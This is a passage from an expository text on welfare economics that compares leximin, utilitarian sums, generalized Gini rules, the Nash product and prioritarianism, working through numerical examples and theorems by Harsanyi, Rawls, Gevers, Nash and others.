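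In one of Harsanyi's moral examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. A is otherwise healthy, while B has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi claims that Rawls's principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate, although it would do A much more good.

That depends on what utility measures. Suppose it measures how good a whole life is, and that either patient would have a lifetime utility of 10 if they died now. The drug would raise A to 80 or B to 12, so the possible outcomes are (80, 10) and (10, 12), and leximin gives the drug to A. But if B's life had been slightly worse so far, so that B would have 9 without the drug and 11 with it, the outcomes would be (80, 9) and (10, 11), and leximin would give the drug to B. So leximin doesn't always favour whoever is sicker, but a very small difference between two people's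 pasts can decide whether one of them gets decades more life.

Harsanyi gives another example, which is harder to answer. A society has resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can use them to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to train someone with a severe intellectual disability who would get only minor satisfaction from the training. The talented person will be better off either way, so leximin chooses the training. Harsanyi then supposes that an expensive treatment could improve the disabled person's condition very slightly, but only if others gave up higher education. Leximin would still give the disabled person priority, no matter how many people lost their education or how much they wanted it.

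According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications because he thought they followed from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replied that we use someone as a means when we use their body or abilities for other people's purposes. Giving a resource to someone who needs it more doesn't do this to the person who misses out. If it did, then sacrificing A's great need to B's trivial one would also treat A as a means. This seems logically right to me, because a principle of respect for both people doesn't settle whose claim is stronger.

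### Rawls's principle is not leximin

Harsanyi applied Rawls's *difference principle* to individual patients and students, but Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions. The principle compares social positions by their shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, not by utility. Arrow described it as a maximin principle "for distribution of goods". Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over it. So even the version that breaks ties as leximin does, which Harsanyi mentions in a footnote, differs from leximin applied to welfare.

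The difference matters in cases where a tiny gain for the worst off means huge losses for others. Rawls replied to such examples that he did not intend his principle for these abstract possibilities, because just institutions wouldn't produce them. A defender of leximin in welfare can't give this reply, because the theorems assume unrestricted domain. The rule therefore has to apply to every logically possible profile, including the one in which a thousand people lose.

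Rawls also had arguments that don't depend on caution about risk. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that people have gained from history. This is a reason to stop the powerful from setting the terms of cooperation, but it doesn't show how to compare a small gain in welfare with a large loss.

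### Complaints and non-interference

Some defenders of leximin say that we shouldn't add up losses across people, because nobody experiences the total loss, which is 97,000 in the case above. In the 1970s Thomas Nagel suggested comparing people's claims one pair at a time and choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person with the most to complain about. The number of people on each side then doesn't matter, because each of the thousand claims is compared separately with the worst-off person's.

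But this leads to leximin only if the strength of a complaint depends on how badly off someone is, and not on how much they lose. The worst-off person loses 1 if we reject the policy, and each of the thousand others loses 97 if we adopt it. If we measure complaints by the size of the loss, each of the others has a stronger complaint than the worst-off person, so we should reject the policy even without adding up different people's complaints. A defender of leximin needs a further reason why moving from 1 to 2 is more urgent than avoiding a fall from 100 to 3. Such a reason is hard to give, since the policy leaves everyone almost as badly off as the worst-off person was at the start.

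In 1988, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson derived leximin using a different condition that makes the number of people irrelevant. If two people have the same utility in each of the two outcomes being compared, one of them can be removed without changing the ranking. We can therefore replace the thousand losers with a single one. Barberà and Jackson combined this condition with anonymity and a preference for mixtures of two lists over extremes, without assuming Hammond equity. D'Aspremont and Gevers find the condition suitable for one person choosing in complete ignorance of the probabilities, but more debatable for a society. Someone who doesn't know how likely a result is has no reason to count it twice, but people with the same utilities are still separate people.

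Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani tried to derive leximin from a liberal idea instead. Their 2009 *harm principle* applies when society strictly prefers one outcome to another and a misfortune then lowers one person's utility in both, possibly by different amounts, without affecting anyone else. If that person is still better off in the outcome that society preferred, society must continue to prefer it. The rationale is that society shouldn't also penalize someone who has suffered a harm that affects no one else. The principle doesn't mention equality or the worst off, but together with strong Pareto and anonymity it implies leximin.

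Suppose society prefers (4, 16) to (5, 6), contrary to leximin. Now the second person suffers a misfortune that lowers 16 to 4.5 and 6 to 4.2, so the outcomes become (4, 4.5) and (5, 4.2). The second person still does better in the first outcome, so by the harm principle society must still prefer it. But by anonymity, (5, 4.2) is as good as (4.2, 5), which gives both people more than (4, 4.5). Society must therefore prefer the second outcome, which is a contradiction. A tie between (4, 16) and (5, 6) also leads to a contradiction, because society would then prefer (4, 16) to (4.9, 6), and the same argument applies.

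The result is surprising, but a utilitarian has a good reason to reject the harm principle. Before the misfortune, the second person had 10 at stake and the first had only 1. Afterwards the second has 0.3 at stake and the first still has 1. A utilitarian would now side with the first person because the second has less to lose, not to punish bad luck. The harm principle rules out this change because, like Hammond equity, it gives no weight to the size of a person's stake, which Harsanyi uses his examples to argue does matter.

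## Rules that use both levels and gains

Leximin doesn't depend on the size of people's gains and losses, and the sum doesn't depend on who is worse off. A planner with cardinal full comparability can compare both levels and gains, and with two people, many rules take both into account. D'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem implying that, in this two-person case, any continuous, anonymous rule that satisfies weak Pareto must give one fixed weight to the worse-off person and the remaining weight to the better-off person. If the worse-off person's weight is 1/2, the rule is the sum, and if it is 1, the rule is maximin. The rule ranks (4, 16) above (9, 9) when that weight is below 7/12.

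### The average plus a term for inequality

For groups of any size, Roberts proved in 1980 that under full comparability, weak Pareto and continuity, the planner must rank lists by a formula of the form

W(u) = ū + g(u₁ − ū, …, uₙ − ū).

Here ū is the average utility, and g depends only on how far each person's utility is from that average. Doubling all these deviations doubles g.

Under weak Pareto and continuity, every list of utilities is as good as some list in which everyone has the same utility, W. If we rewrite each person's utility u as a + bu, with b positive, the two lists must still tie, so the common level becomes a + bW. Subtracting the average from everyone's utility therefore lowers the common level by the average. The remainder depends only on the deviations from the average, and multiplying those deviations by b multiplies the remainder by b.

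The table applies five such rules to the list (4, 9, 20), which has an average of 11 and deviations of −7, −2 and 9.

| Rule | Term added to the average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (as an average) | 0 | 11 |
| Maximin | Lowest deviation: −7 | 4 |
| Half average, half minimum | Half the lowest deviation: −3.5 | 7.5 |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the bottom up | Weighted average of the deviations: −2.67 | 8.33 |
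| Average minus spread | Root of the summed squares of the deviations, divided by 3 and subtracted: −3.86 | 7.14 |

Leximin is missing because it violates continuity, but it agrees with maximin whenever the lowest utilities differ. The last rule, an example from Roberts, shows that not every g is allowed. If we subtracted the full standard deviation instead, (0, 0, 3) would score −0.41 and (0, 0, 0) would score 0, so raising the third person's utility from 0 to 3 would lower the score.

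The formula cannot represent an aversion to inequality that grows as inequality grows. In another of Roberts's examples, a planner considers (8, 14) exactly as good as (10, 10). Rewriting utility as 5 + u/2 turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), and rewriting it as 2u − 10 turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). Both leave 10 unchanged, so the planner must therefore consider (9, 12) and (6, 18) as good as (10, 10) too. The better-off person must gain 2 units for each unit the worse-off person loses, whether the gap between them is 3 or 12.

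The ranking also can't depend on whether everyone is poor or rich. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (Sakamoto 2021) illustrates this with incomes in place of utilities. A planner who chooses ($1, $5, $10) over ($2, $3, $5) must also choose ($11 million, $15 million, $20 million) over ($12 million, $13 million, $15 million), and vice versa.

Many rules still remain. If we also require that moving part of the way towards a better outcome never makes things worse, the planner must rank outcomes by the lowest of several weighted averages of people's welfare. Mononen used this family of rules to recover comparisons of welfare from society's choices. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the abundance of rules "an embarrassment of riches" and look for further conditions.

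### Weights that depend on position

Weymark proposed the *generalized Gini* rules in 1981. To apply one, we arrange the utilities in increasing order, multiply each by a weight for its position, and add the results. The weights never increase along this order, so the worse off count at least as much as the better off.

The earlier example with weights of 5, 3 and 1 showed that these rules violate separability. To see why, suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the choice is between x and y. Two people have utilities of (4, 18) in x and (9, 9) in y, and a bystander has the same utility in both.

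| Bystander's utility | Score of x | Score of y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3·4 + 2·18 + 20 = 68 | 3·9 + 2·9 + 20 = 65 | x |
| 0 | 3·0 + 2·4 + 18 = 26 | 3·0 + 2·9 + 9 = 27 | y |

When the bystander has 20, the other two people are in the two lowest positions. In the move from y to x, the first person loses 5 at a weight of 3 and the second gains 9 at a weight of 2, so the weighted total rises by 3. When the bystander has 0, the weights are 2 and 1, and the same move lowers the total by 1.

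A mixture of the average and the minimum is a generalized Gini rule in which everyone except the worst-off person has the same weight. Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, derived these mixtures from axioms. Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, also derived them from axioms and used them to explain choices that violate the standard theory.

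Mixtures avoid the most extreme implications of leximin. A planner who counts the average and the minimum equally would reject the earlier policy that raises one person from 1 to 2 and lowers a thousand others from 100 to 3, because the score falls from about 50.5 to 2.5. But the worst-off person still has 1,002 times the weight of anyone else in this group, so the planner would lower each of the thousand others by 1 to raise the worst-off person by 1. In a group of a million, the multiple would be about a million.

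Udo Ebert showed in 1988 that the Gini rules satisfy a weaker form of separability, *rank-separability*. It applies to lists arranged in increasing order, and requires that positions with the same utility in both lists have no influence on the ranking. Raising the bystander from 18 to 20 therefore can't change the ranking, because she has the highest utility (or ties for it) either way. Under full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and the Pigou-Dalton principle, the generalized Gini rules are the only ones that satisfy rank-separability. Roberts's rule of subtracting the spread violates it, because it ranks y slightly above x when the bystander is at 18, but x above y when she is at 20.

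If we drop continuity, the remaining rules are those that Sakamoto (2020) calls *generalized leximin* in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*. These rules divide the positions into consecutive blocks, compare weighted sums for the lowest block, and move to the next block only to break ties. For example, if the bottom two positions form a block with equal weights, (4, 10, 30) ranks above (5, 8, 90) because 4 + 10 is more than 5 + 8. Leximin is the case where each block contains a single position.

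### What full separability leaves

Full separability rules out the compromises. For groups of at least three people, *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (Gevers and Deschamps 1978) shows that a social welfare functional with unrestricted domain must be either leximin or *weakly utilitarian* if it satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity and invariance under cardinal full comparability. A weakly utilitarian rule ranks one outcome above another whenever the first has the larger sum of utilities. When the sums are equal, as with (0, 20) and (10, 10), it can declare a tie or use another test, such as leximin or even leximax. Without minimal equity, the rule could also be leximax itself.

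There must be at least three people because, with two, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto. If one of the two is unaffected, strong Pareto already ranks the alternatives by the other's preference.

D'Aspremont and Gevers considered the original proof too long to sketch in their survey, but Sakamoto found a simpler one. Suppose two people have utilities of 0 and 30, and we compare this with both having c, while everyone else's utility stays the same. Strong Pareto makes the equal outcome better if c is 30 and worse if c is 0, so there is a cutoff somewhere in between. Say it is 10, a third of the way up. A common rewriting can turn 0 and 30 into any other pair of unequal utilities. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who the two people are, and separability makes everyone else's utilities irrelevant. So the cutoff must be a third of the way up for every pair.

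With this cutoff, a gain of 1 for the worse-off person justifies any loss below 2 for the better-off person, but no loss above 2. Now take three people:

| Step | Utilities | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 10, 30) | |
| 1 | (0, 11.8, 27) | The third person loses 3, the second gains 1.8 |
| 2 | (1, 10, 27) | The second person loses 1.8, the first gains 1 |

Each step is an improvement, since the loss is less than twice the gain. So (1, 10, 27) is better than (0, 10, 30). But the second person has 10 in both, so by separability we can compare them using only the other two people. The first gains 1 and the third loses 3, which is more than the cutoff allows, so (1, 10, 27) is also worse.

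More generally, if a gain of 1 justifies a loss of up to k between neighbours, two steps justify a loss of up to k² between the bottom and the top. Separability requires that limit to be k as well. The two limits agree if k is 1, which gives the sum. If the cutoff is at the very bottom, any gain for the worse-off person justifies any loss for the better-off person who stays above them, and the rule is leximin. If the cutoff is at the very top, the rule is leximax. A Gini rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1 avoids the contradiction by allowing a loss of 2 between neighbours and 4 between the ends, but the limit for two people then depends on whether a third person stands between them, which separability forbids.

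The extra information therefore helps a planner who accepts separability very little. Comparisons of gains alone led to the sum, and comparisons of levels alone led to leximin (or leximax). With both kinds of comparison, the planner still has to choose between the sum and leximin, but can no longer justify the choice by missing information. Continuity would select the sum, as Eric Maskin showed in 1978. Balasubramanian (2015), in *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, gives a direct proof for weighted sums that also yields Ebert's result about weights by position. But continuity is a requirement about small changes, and it seems a weak reason for ignoring how welfare is distributed.

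### Whether unaffected people should matter

The case for separability is that a bystander who fares equally well in x and y has nothing at stake, so her situation should not affect the choice. Suppose she died a century ago, and historians discover that her life was much worse than they had believed, with a utility of 0 instead of 20. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, this discovery would reverse the choice between x and y for two people alive today, which is hard to accept. Moulin also makes a practical argument that separability saves the planner from settling who belongs to the group. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to independence, which saves the planner from listing every possible outcome. Both conditions make a rule easier to apply, including for the control engineers whom Hall and colleagues advise to choose objectives by their axioms and the available information.

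Egalitarians have a reason to count the bystander's utility. For three people, weights of 3, 2 and 1 amount to taking twice the total utility and subtracting the gap between the best off and the worst off. Moving from y to x raises the total by 4, which adds 8 to the score. If the bystander has 20, the move also widens the gap from 11 to 16, which subtracts 5, so x scores higher. If she has 0, the gap widens from 9 to 18, which subtracts 9, so y scores higher. Inequality is a feature of the whole group, so a planner who subtracts it from the total has to know the bystander's utility. This doesn't give her a say in the decision, since she is indifferent between x and y and her utility matters only because it affects how the other two stand relative to the group.

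A defender of separability can reply that if being behind others makes someone's life worse, a broad measure of utility already includes this, and subtracting inequality counts it twice. The egalitarian therefore has to claim that inequality is bad apart from its effects on anyone's welfare. She can also answer the example of the dead bystander by comparing only people who share a society. But then the planner has to decide who belongs to that society, which is the difficulty Moulin wanted to avoid.

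Sakamoto considers separability the least legitimate of the conditions and calls the theorem of Gevers and Deschamps "a kind of impossibility theorem". He argues that separable rules ignore relative inequality altogether. This overstates the problem, because leximin is separable and ranks (9, 9) above (4, 16). A separable rule can respond to a gap between two people the choice affects, but not to the gap between either of them and someone unaffected.

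Separability also rules out compromises only when combined with the invariance requirement. Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, works with comparisons of welfare differences and levels in a single situation, without conditions that link different profiles. If these comparisons are complete, fairly weak assumptions make it meaningful to say how many times larger one person's gain is than another's, and many rules remain available. Under the usual invariance requirement, a separable compromise needs more information than full comparability provides. For example, adding up the square roots of utilities is separable and averse to inequality, and it ranks (4, 16) and (9, 9) equally. But if we add 100 to everyone's utility, (104, 116) ranks above (109, 109), so the rule needs a fixed zero for utility.

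## The Nash product: comparing proportional gains

The *Nash product* multiplies people's utilities together, which requires a fixed zero for each person but no common unit. It compares only proportional changes, so doubling one person's utility always makes up for halving another's. Adding the logarithms of utilities, one of the electricity grid operator's options, gives the same ranking.

### From bargaining to social welfare

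The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational people would share the benefits of cooperating. He derived each person's utility from choices between gambles and set its zero at the outcome where the two don't cooperate, but the unit of each person's utility remained arbitrary.

In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so that Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60). Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by 14% and raises Jack's by 25%. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 10 would reverse the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product.

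Nash assumed that the two people never settle for an agreement if another is better for both, that they gain equally if their options are symmetric, and that they still choose the same agreement if some of the other options disappear. To prove that they must maximise the product, he rescaled their utilities so that the agreement with the largest product became (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit in a symmetric square with (1, 1) on its outer edge. The two people would choose (1, 1) from the whole square, so they also choose it from the real options inside it.

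A bargaining solution only picks an agreement, but a planner needs a ranking of all outcomes. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, supplied one by assuming an *origin*, which they describe as "one of the worst states for all individuals". Everyone's death might serve as the origin. Their main condition is a weak form of independence, under which the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank gambles over x, y and the origin. They add a Pareto condition, anonymity and continuity, and prove that only the Nash product satisfies all four.

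Each person's preferences over gambles that include the origin show the proportions between their gains. If x is (4, 16), y is (9, 9) and the origin is (0, 0), the first person finds x exactly as good as a 4/9 chance of y and a 5/9 chance of the origin. They would therefore accept up to a 56% risk of the origin, the worst outcome, to get y instead of x. The second person would accept up to a 44% risk to get x instead of y. With two people, the product is always higher for the option preferred by the person who would accept the larger risk. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* (Hanany, 2008) compares such probabilities directly, which extends the idea to people who don't follow expected utility theory.

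Sen's theorem that only dictatorship is possible without interpersonal comparisons doesn't apply here, because it assumes full independence. Under that condition, the planner couldn't consider the origin when ranking x and y, but the Nash product measures each person's gain from the origin.

### Which rules a ratio scale permits

Suppose instead that utility has a meaningful zero and only its units are arbitrary. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, determined which continuous orderings a planner can then use. The answer depends on whether utilities can be zero or negative.

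| Possible utilities | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Weighted product, where some weights may be zero | Weighted product with positive weights |
| Positive or zero | Weighted product, where some weights may be zero | No ordering |
| Any number | Dictatorship | No ordering |

A weighted product raises each person's utility to a fixed power before multiplying. With powers of 1 and 3, the utilities (4, 16) score 16,384 and (9, 9) score 6,561. Anonymity requires the powers to be equal.

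Comparing (4, 16) with (8, 8) shows why positive utilities lead to the product. Dividing the first person's utilities by 4 and the second's by 8 gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), which tie by anonymity. So (4, 16) ties with (8, 8), and (9, 9) is better than both. This is the proof for utilitarianism applied to logarithms, because dividing utilities by a constant subtracts a constant from their logarithms. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, use logarithms to explain the weighted version. If units are arbitrary, only differences between log utilities can matter, and a theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that outcomes are compared by a weighted sum of those differences.

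Strong Pareto fails if someone can have a utility of zero. The lists (9t, 16) and (16t, 9) have the same product for every positive t. As t shrinks to zero, they approach (0, 16) and (0, 9), so by continuity these two must tie, even though the second person is better off in (0, 16). The same problem arises with unequal weights.

With negative utilities, the product no longer makes sense. It gives (−4, −16) a score of 64 and (−1, −1) a score of 1, although both people are better off in the second list. Weymark and Tsui proved that no other formula repairs this without creating a dictator. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof, which goes like this for two people:

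1. Rescaling can turn any list with a positive first number and a negative second number into any other such list. All of them must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They can't all tie with it, because some are better for both people than others. The same is true of lists with a negative first number and a positive second number.
2. Suppose that all the lists in step 1 are worse than (0, 0). Then (0, −1) is also worse than (0, 0), because (1, −0.5) is better for both people and still worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) is worse than any list close enough to (0, 0), say (−0.1, 0). By the same reasoning, (−0.1, 0) is worse than a list even closer to (0, 0), say (0, −0.01).
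3. But if (0, −1) is worse than (−0.1, 0), multiplying the second person's utilities by 0.01 shows that (0, −0.01) is worse than (−0.1, 0). This contradicts step 2.
4. So lists with one person above zero and the other below must sometimes beat (0, 0). Say they do when the first person is the one above zero. By weak Pareto, every list that gives the first person a positive utility then beats (0, 0), whatever the second person has. A parallel argument shows that every list that gives the first person a negative utility is worse than (0, 0).
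5. It follows that (2, 0) beats (1, 0). If they tied, halving the first person's utilities would make (1, 0) tie with (0.5, 0), and so on, until continuity made (2, 0) tie with (0, 0). And (2, −100) must also beat (1, 0). Otherwise we could rescale −100 towards 0 and conclude that (2, 0) doesn't beat (1, 0).

The first person's gain of 1 therefore outweighs the second's loss of 100, and would outweigh any other loss. Nebel suggests that this theorem may be the best argument that an ethically defensible continuous ordering requires comparisons between people, since it assumes less than the earlier results about dictatorship.

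Naumova and Yanovskaya (2001), in *Nash social welfare orderings*, avoid the result by requiring continuity only among lists with the same pattern of positive and negative utilities, which makes strong Pareto possible. A product-type formula ranks the lists within each pattern, and a fixed ranking of the patterns can settle comparisons between them. But if lists with everyone above zero rank first, (0.001, 0.001) ranks above (−0.001, 1,000,000). The first person's gain of 0.002 then outweighs the second person's loss of almost 1,000,000, so zero would have to mark something of enormous moral importance.

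### How much depends on the benchmark

The choice of benchmark can change the ranking even when everyone stays above it. The product ranks (9, 9) above (4, 16) when the benchmark is 0, but the earlier example of adding 100 to both people's utilities showed that the order reverses when the benchmark is −100. The switch happens at −8.5. When the benchmark is far below everyone's utility, gains and losses between outcomes are small relative to utilities measured from it, so the product ranks outcomes almost as the sum does. Moving the benchmark up towards 4 favours (9, 9) more strongly, because the first person's utility above the benchmark in (4, 16) shrinks to almost nothing.

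When someone is exactly at the benchmark, the product is zero however well off everyone else is. With the benchmark at 4, the lists (4, 16) and (4, 1,000) tie, and both rank below (4.1, 4.1). If every available outcome leaves someone at the benchmark, all of them tie. A common remedy is to put as many people as possible above the benchmark and then maximise the product of their gains. This makes the number of people above the benchmark more important than any gain for those already above it.

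Of the several possible benchmarks, Nash used the utility each person would have without an agreement. This makes sense for predicting a bargain but is harder to defend as a standard of fairness. Suppose two people divide 100 units of utility. If both would have 0 without an agreement, maximizing the product gives each of them 50. If the first person has savings and would have 20 without an agreement, that person gets 60 and the other gets 40. The benchmark therefore turns an existing advantage into a larger share, which Rawls wanted fair terms of cooperation to prevent.

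Moulin points out that under the product, people gain nothing by exaggerating how intensely they like something, but always gain by raising their own zero. In the example, the first person would also get 60 by persuading the planner that anything below 20 is unacceptable. The planner therefore needs an objective way to set the zero.

The worst available outcome for each person is objective, but then the benchmark changes with the options. Moulin describes two managers, Ann and Bob, who share a shop that they can run in three ways:

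| | Mode a | Mode b | Mode c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's sales | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Bob's sales | 80 | 110 | 150 |

The managers can divide the year between these modes. Their benchmarks are their lowest possible sales, 30 for Ann and 80 for Bob. Using mode b all year gives them 20 and 30 above their benchmarks, for a product of 600. Splitting the year between a and b gives 25 and 15, for a product of 375. If mode c becomes unavailable, Ann's benchmark rises to 50, and the product falls to 0 for mode b and 75 for the split. The ranking reverses even though neither plan uses mode c. Relative utilitarianism has the same defect.

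Keeping the origin the same across decisions avoids this problem. It still violates full independence, but this seems acceptable because adding or removing ordinary options can't change the ranking. If welfare has a natural zero, the planner doesn't need to violate independence at all. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), the cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed such a zero, the point between pleasure and pain where having an experience for any length of time is as good as not having it (reviewed in Browning and Veit 2021, *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*).

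But with this zero, many policies leave some people in pain and others not. Narens and Skyrms find "no obvious way" to combine the two, as the theorem about negative utilities would lead us to expect. They also cannot use the product to compare groups of different sizes, because the result depends on the unit of utility. Adding a person with a utility of 0.5 halves the product, but if the unit is a tenth the size, the same person has a utility of 5 and adding them multiplies the product by five.

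The Nash product is also difficult to apply under risk. Suppose a coin toss gives two people utilities of (1, 9) or (9, 1), and the alternative gives them (4, 4) for certain. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 5, so if we multiply expected utilities, the toss scores 25 and the alternative 16. If we instead multiply utilities within each outcome, the toss scores 9, and the planner rejects it although both people prefer it. Multiplying expected utilities respects their preference but makes society's preferences violate expected utility theory, because a coin toss between two outcomes that each score 9 scores 25. Someone who accepts Diamond's argument that tossing a coin can be fairer than choosing directly may welcome this violation.

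### Whether proportional gains are what matters

Ignoring units of utility is attractive when people differ in taste. Suppose ten colleagues share a radio. Six like only one station, and four like only another. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the first station all day, while leximin divides the time equally. Maximizing the product gives the stations 60% and 40% of the time, which Moulin finds an appealing compromise. If one of the four claims to enjoy the music a hundred times as much as everyone else, maximizing the sum means playing that person's station all day, but maximizing the product still gives the same 60/40 split.

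Moulin thinks the right answer is different when a rescuer can help only one of several sinking boats. Most people would go to the boat with the most passengers. If drowning has a utility of zero and the rescuer may use a lottery, maximizing the product gives a boat with four people a 40% chance of rescue when there are two boats and the other has six.

Maximizing the product can also give all the benefit of one person's talent to someone else. In another of Moulin's examples, two equally productive people work for themselves and each reach a utility of 10. One of them then becomes twice as productive. Under leximin, both rise to 12. Under the product, the talented person stays at 10 and the other rises to 15. Maximizing the sum even lowers the talented person to 6.7, while raising the other to 20.

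The most serious objection is that differences in units may reflect real differences in need. In the earlier example, a healthy person and an ill person share an income of 100, and the ill person gets half as much utility from any given income. Maximizing the sum gives the ill person 20, leximin gives her 80, and maximizing the product gives her 50. She gets the same 50 she would get if she were healthy, because halving all her utilities is just a change of unit. A planner who can't compare units has no basis for doing otherwise. But if the illness really halves the utility she gets from income, the product leaves out the fact most relevant to the decision.

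If one person would pay $10 for a ticket and another would pay $90, maximizing the product means tossing a coin, just as it would if both would pay $50. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that the scale of utilities carries information when they represent willingness to pay, so we should then drop the invariance condition. It derives the sum instead, which here is economic surplus. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) favours the product but suggests that such coin tosses help explain why it has received little attention. The problem is smaller when a decision recurs. If one person values a parking space three times as much on Monday as on Tuesday, and another values both days equally, maximizing the product gives the space to the first person on Monday and the second on Tuesday, which reflects each person's priorities without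 comparing their units.

So the case for the product depends on an unusual combination of views, in which welfare has a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Browning and Veit doubt that welfare lacks a common unit, arguing that people's similar anatomy and evolutionary history could support facts about how intense one person's experience is relative to another's. If so, a planner could add utilities, or give extra weight to the worse off on other grounds.

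### Recent characterizations

Nakada and Nakamura loosen the product so that it can leave some choices open. One of their *coarse Nash solutions* uses several weighted products and rejects an option only if another scores higher on all of them. With equal weights, (9, 9) beats (4, 16), but with 0.3 for the first person and 0.7 for the second, (4, 16) wins. A planner who finds both sets of weights reasonable could choose either option. These solutions keep invariance to people's units but weaken Nash's assumption about what happens when the set of options changes. Critics had already criticized Nash's version for another reason. If two people would split 100 equally and we remove every option that gives the second more than 50, Nash's solution doesn't change, although the second person now gets the most she could. But any planner who picks the best option from a fixed ranking has to accept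 this.

Another argument for the product does not assume that units are arbitrary. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh 2026) studies the division of indivisible goods among people whose utilities add up across goods. An allocation is *envy-free up to k goods* if nobody would prefer another person's bundle after we removed some k goods from it. It is *proportional up to k goods* if k more goods would be enough to give each person an equal share of the total value, by that person's own valuation. Among rules that maximise a continuous, strictly increasing function of positive utilities, only the product guarantees either property whenever everyone can receive something of value. This holds for any fixed k, even if all the goods are identical. For example, suppose two people divide 22 identical tickets, worth 1 each to the first person and 10 each to the second.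 The sum gives all 22 to the second person, leximin gives 20 to the first, and the product gives 11 to each.

This is a good reason to use the product when people have equal claims to a stock of goods, but a weaker reason to use it for health policy. The ill person with half of the income has no reason to envy the healthy person's money, but she still has only half as much utility.

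## Prioritarianism and the Atkinson family

The Nash product is equivalent to adding up the logarithms of people's utilities, so a gain of 1 counts for more when it goes to someone with 4 than to someone with 16. This extra weight is a by-product of ignoring the units in which each person's utility is measured. Prioritarians favour the worse off deliberately, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They assume that we can compare people's utilities.

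### Priority and equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this view in a 1991 lecture, starting from a choice Thomas Nagel described. Nagel can move his family to the city, where his second child could get treatment for a serious health condition, or to a suburb, where his healthy first child would be happier. Parfit assigned the children utilities of (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb. The suburb has the larger sum, 34 against 30. Nagel thought choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision.

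Parfit saw two reasons for choosing the city. One is that inequality between the children is bad in itself. The other, which he called the Priority View, is that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are". If a misfortune lowered the first child to the second child's level and helped nobody, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to accept that this was an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. On the Priority View, it would not be an improvement in any respect. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

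The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) uses a definition that Matthew Adler and others have made standard. An outcome's score is

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Concavity means that the same gain in utility adds less to g the higher the level it starts from. The square root is one such function.

We can also write any prioritarian ranking as total utility minus a measure of inequality. If we rank distributions by the sum of the square roots of utilities, (4, 16) is as good as 9 for each person, so its score is its total of 20 minus 2 for inequality. A planner can therefore hold a prioritarian ranking for egalitarian reasons, and we can't tell which reasons she has from her choices between outcomes without risk.

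### Deriving the rule

Blackorby and colleagues prove that, with at least three people, a social welfare ordering satisfies separability, continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity if and only if it is *generalized utilitarian*. Such a rule applies the same continuous, increasing function g to each person's utility and adds the results. Their proof relies on a general theorem about separable functions, but we can see why the rule is a sum by using one person's loss to measure another's gain.

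Suppose the planner considers the two lists in each of these pairs equally good. By separability, the third person's utility c makes no difference.

- (9, 9, c) and (4, 16, c)
- (9, 16, c) and (4, 25, c)

Raising the second person from 9 to 16 exactly makes up for the first person's fall from 9 to 4, and so does raising the second person from 16 to 25. If the planner is adding something up, the two rises must have the same value, and they must still have the same value when we measure them against someone else's loss. Suppose that the rise from 9 to 16 also makes up for a fall from 4 to 1 for the third person. Then all of these lists are equally good:

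(4, 25, 1), (9, 16, 1), (9, 9, 4), (4, 16, 4).

Comparing the first list with the last shows that the rise from 16 to 25 also makes up for the third person's fall, so we can give both rises a length of 1, for example by setting g(9) = 3, g(16) = 4 and g(25) = 5. Continuity lets us repeat this with smaller and smaller losses until g has a value everywhere, and anonymity makes g the same for everyone.

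Blackorby and colleagues also derive full separability from a weaker assumption, that the planner ignores people who are already dead and whose birth date, lifespan and utility are the same in both outcomes. Under Pareto indifference, dates don't matter in themselves, so we can replace any unaffected person with someone who lived long ago and had the same lifetime utility. A planner who ignores the unaffected dead must therefore ignore everyone who is unaffected.

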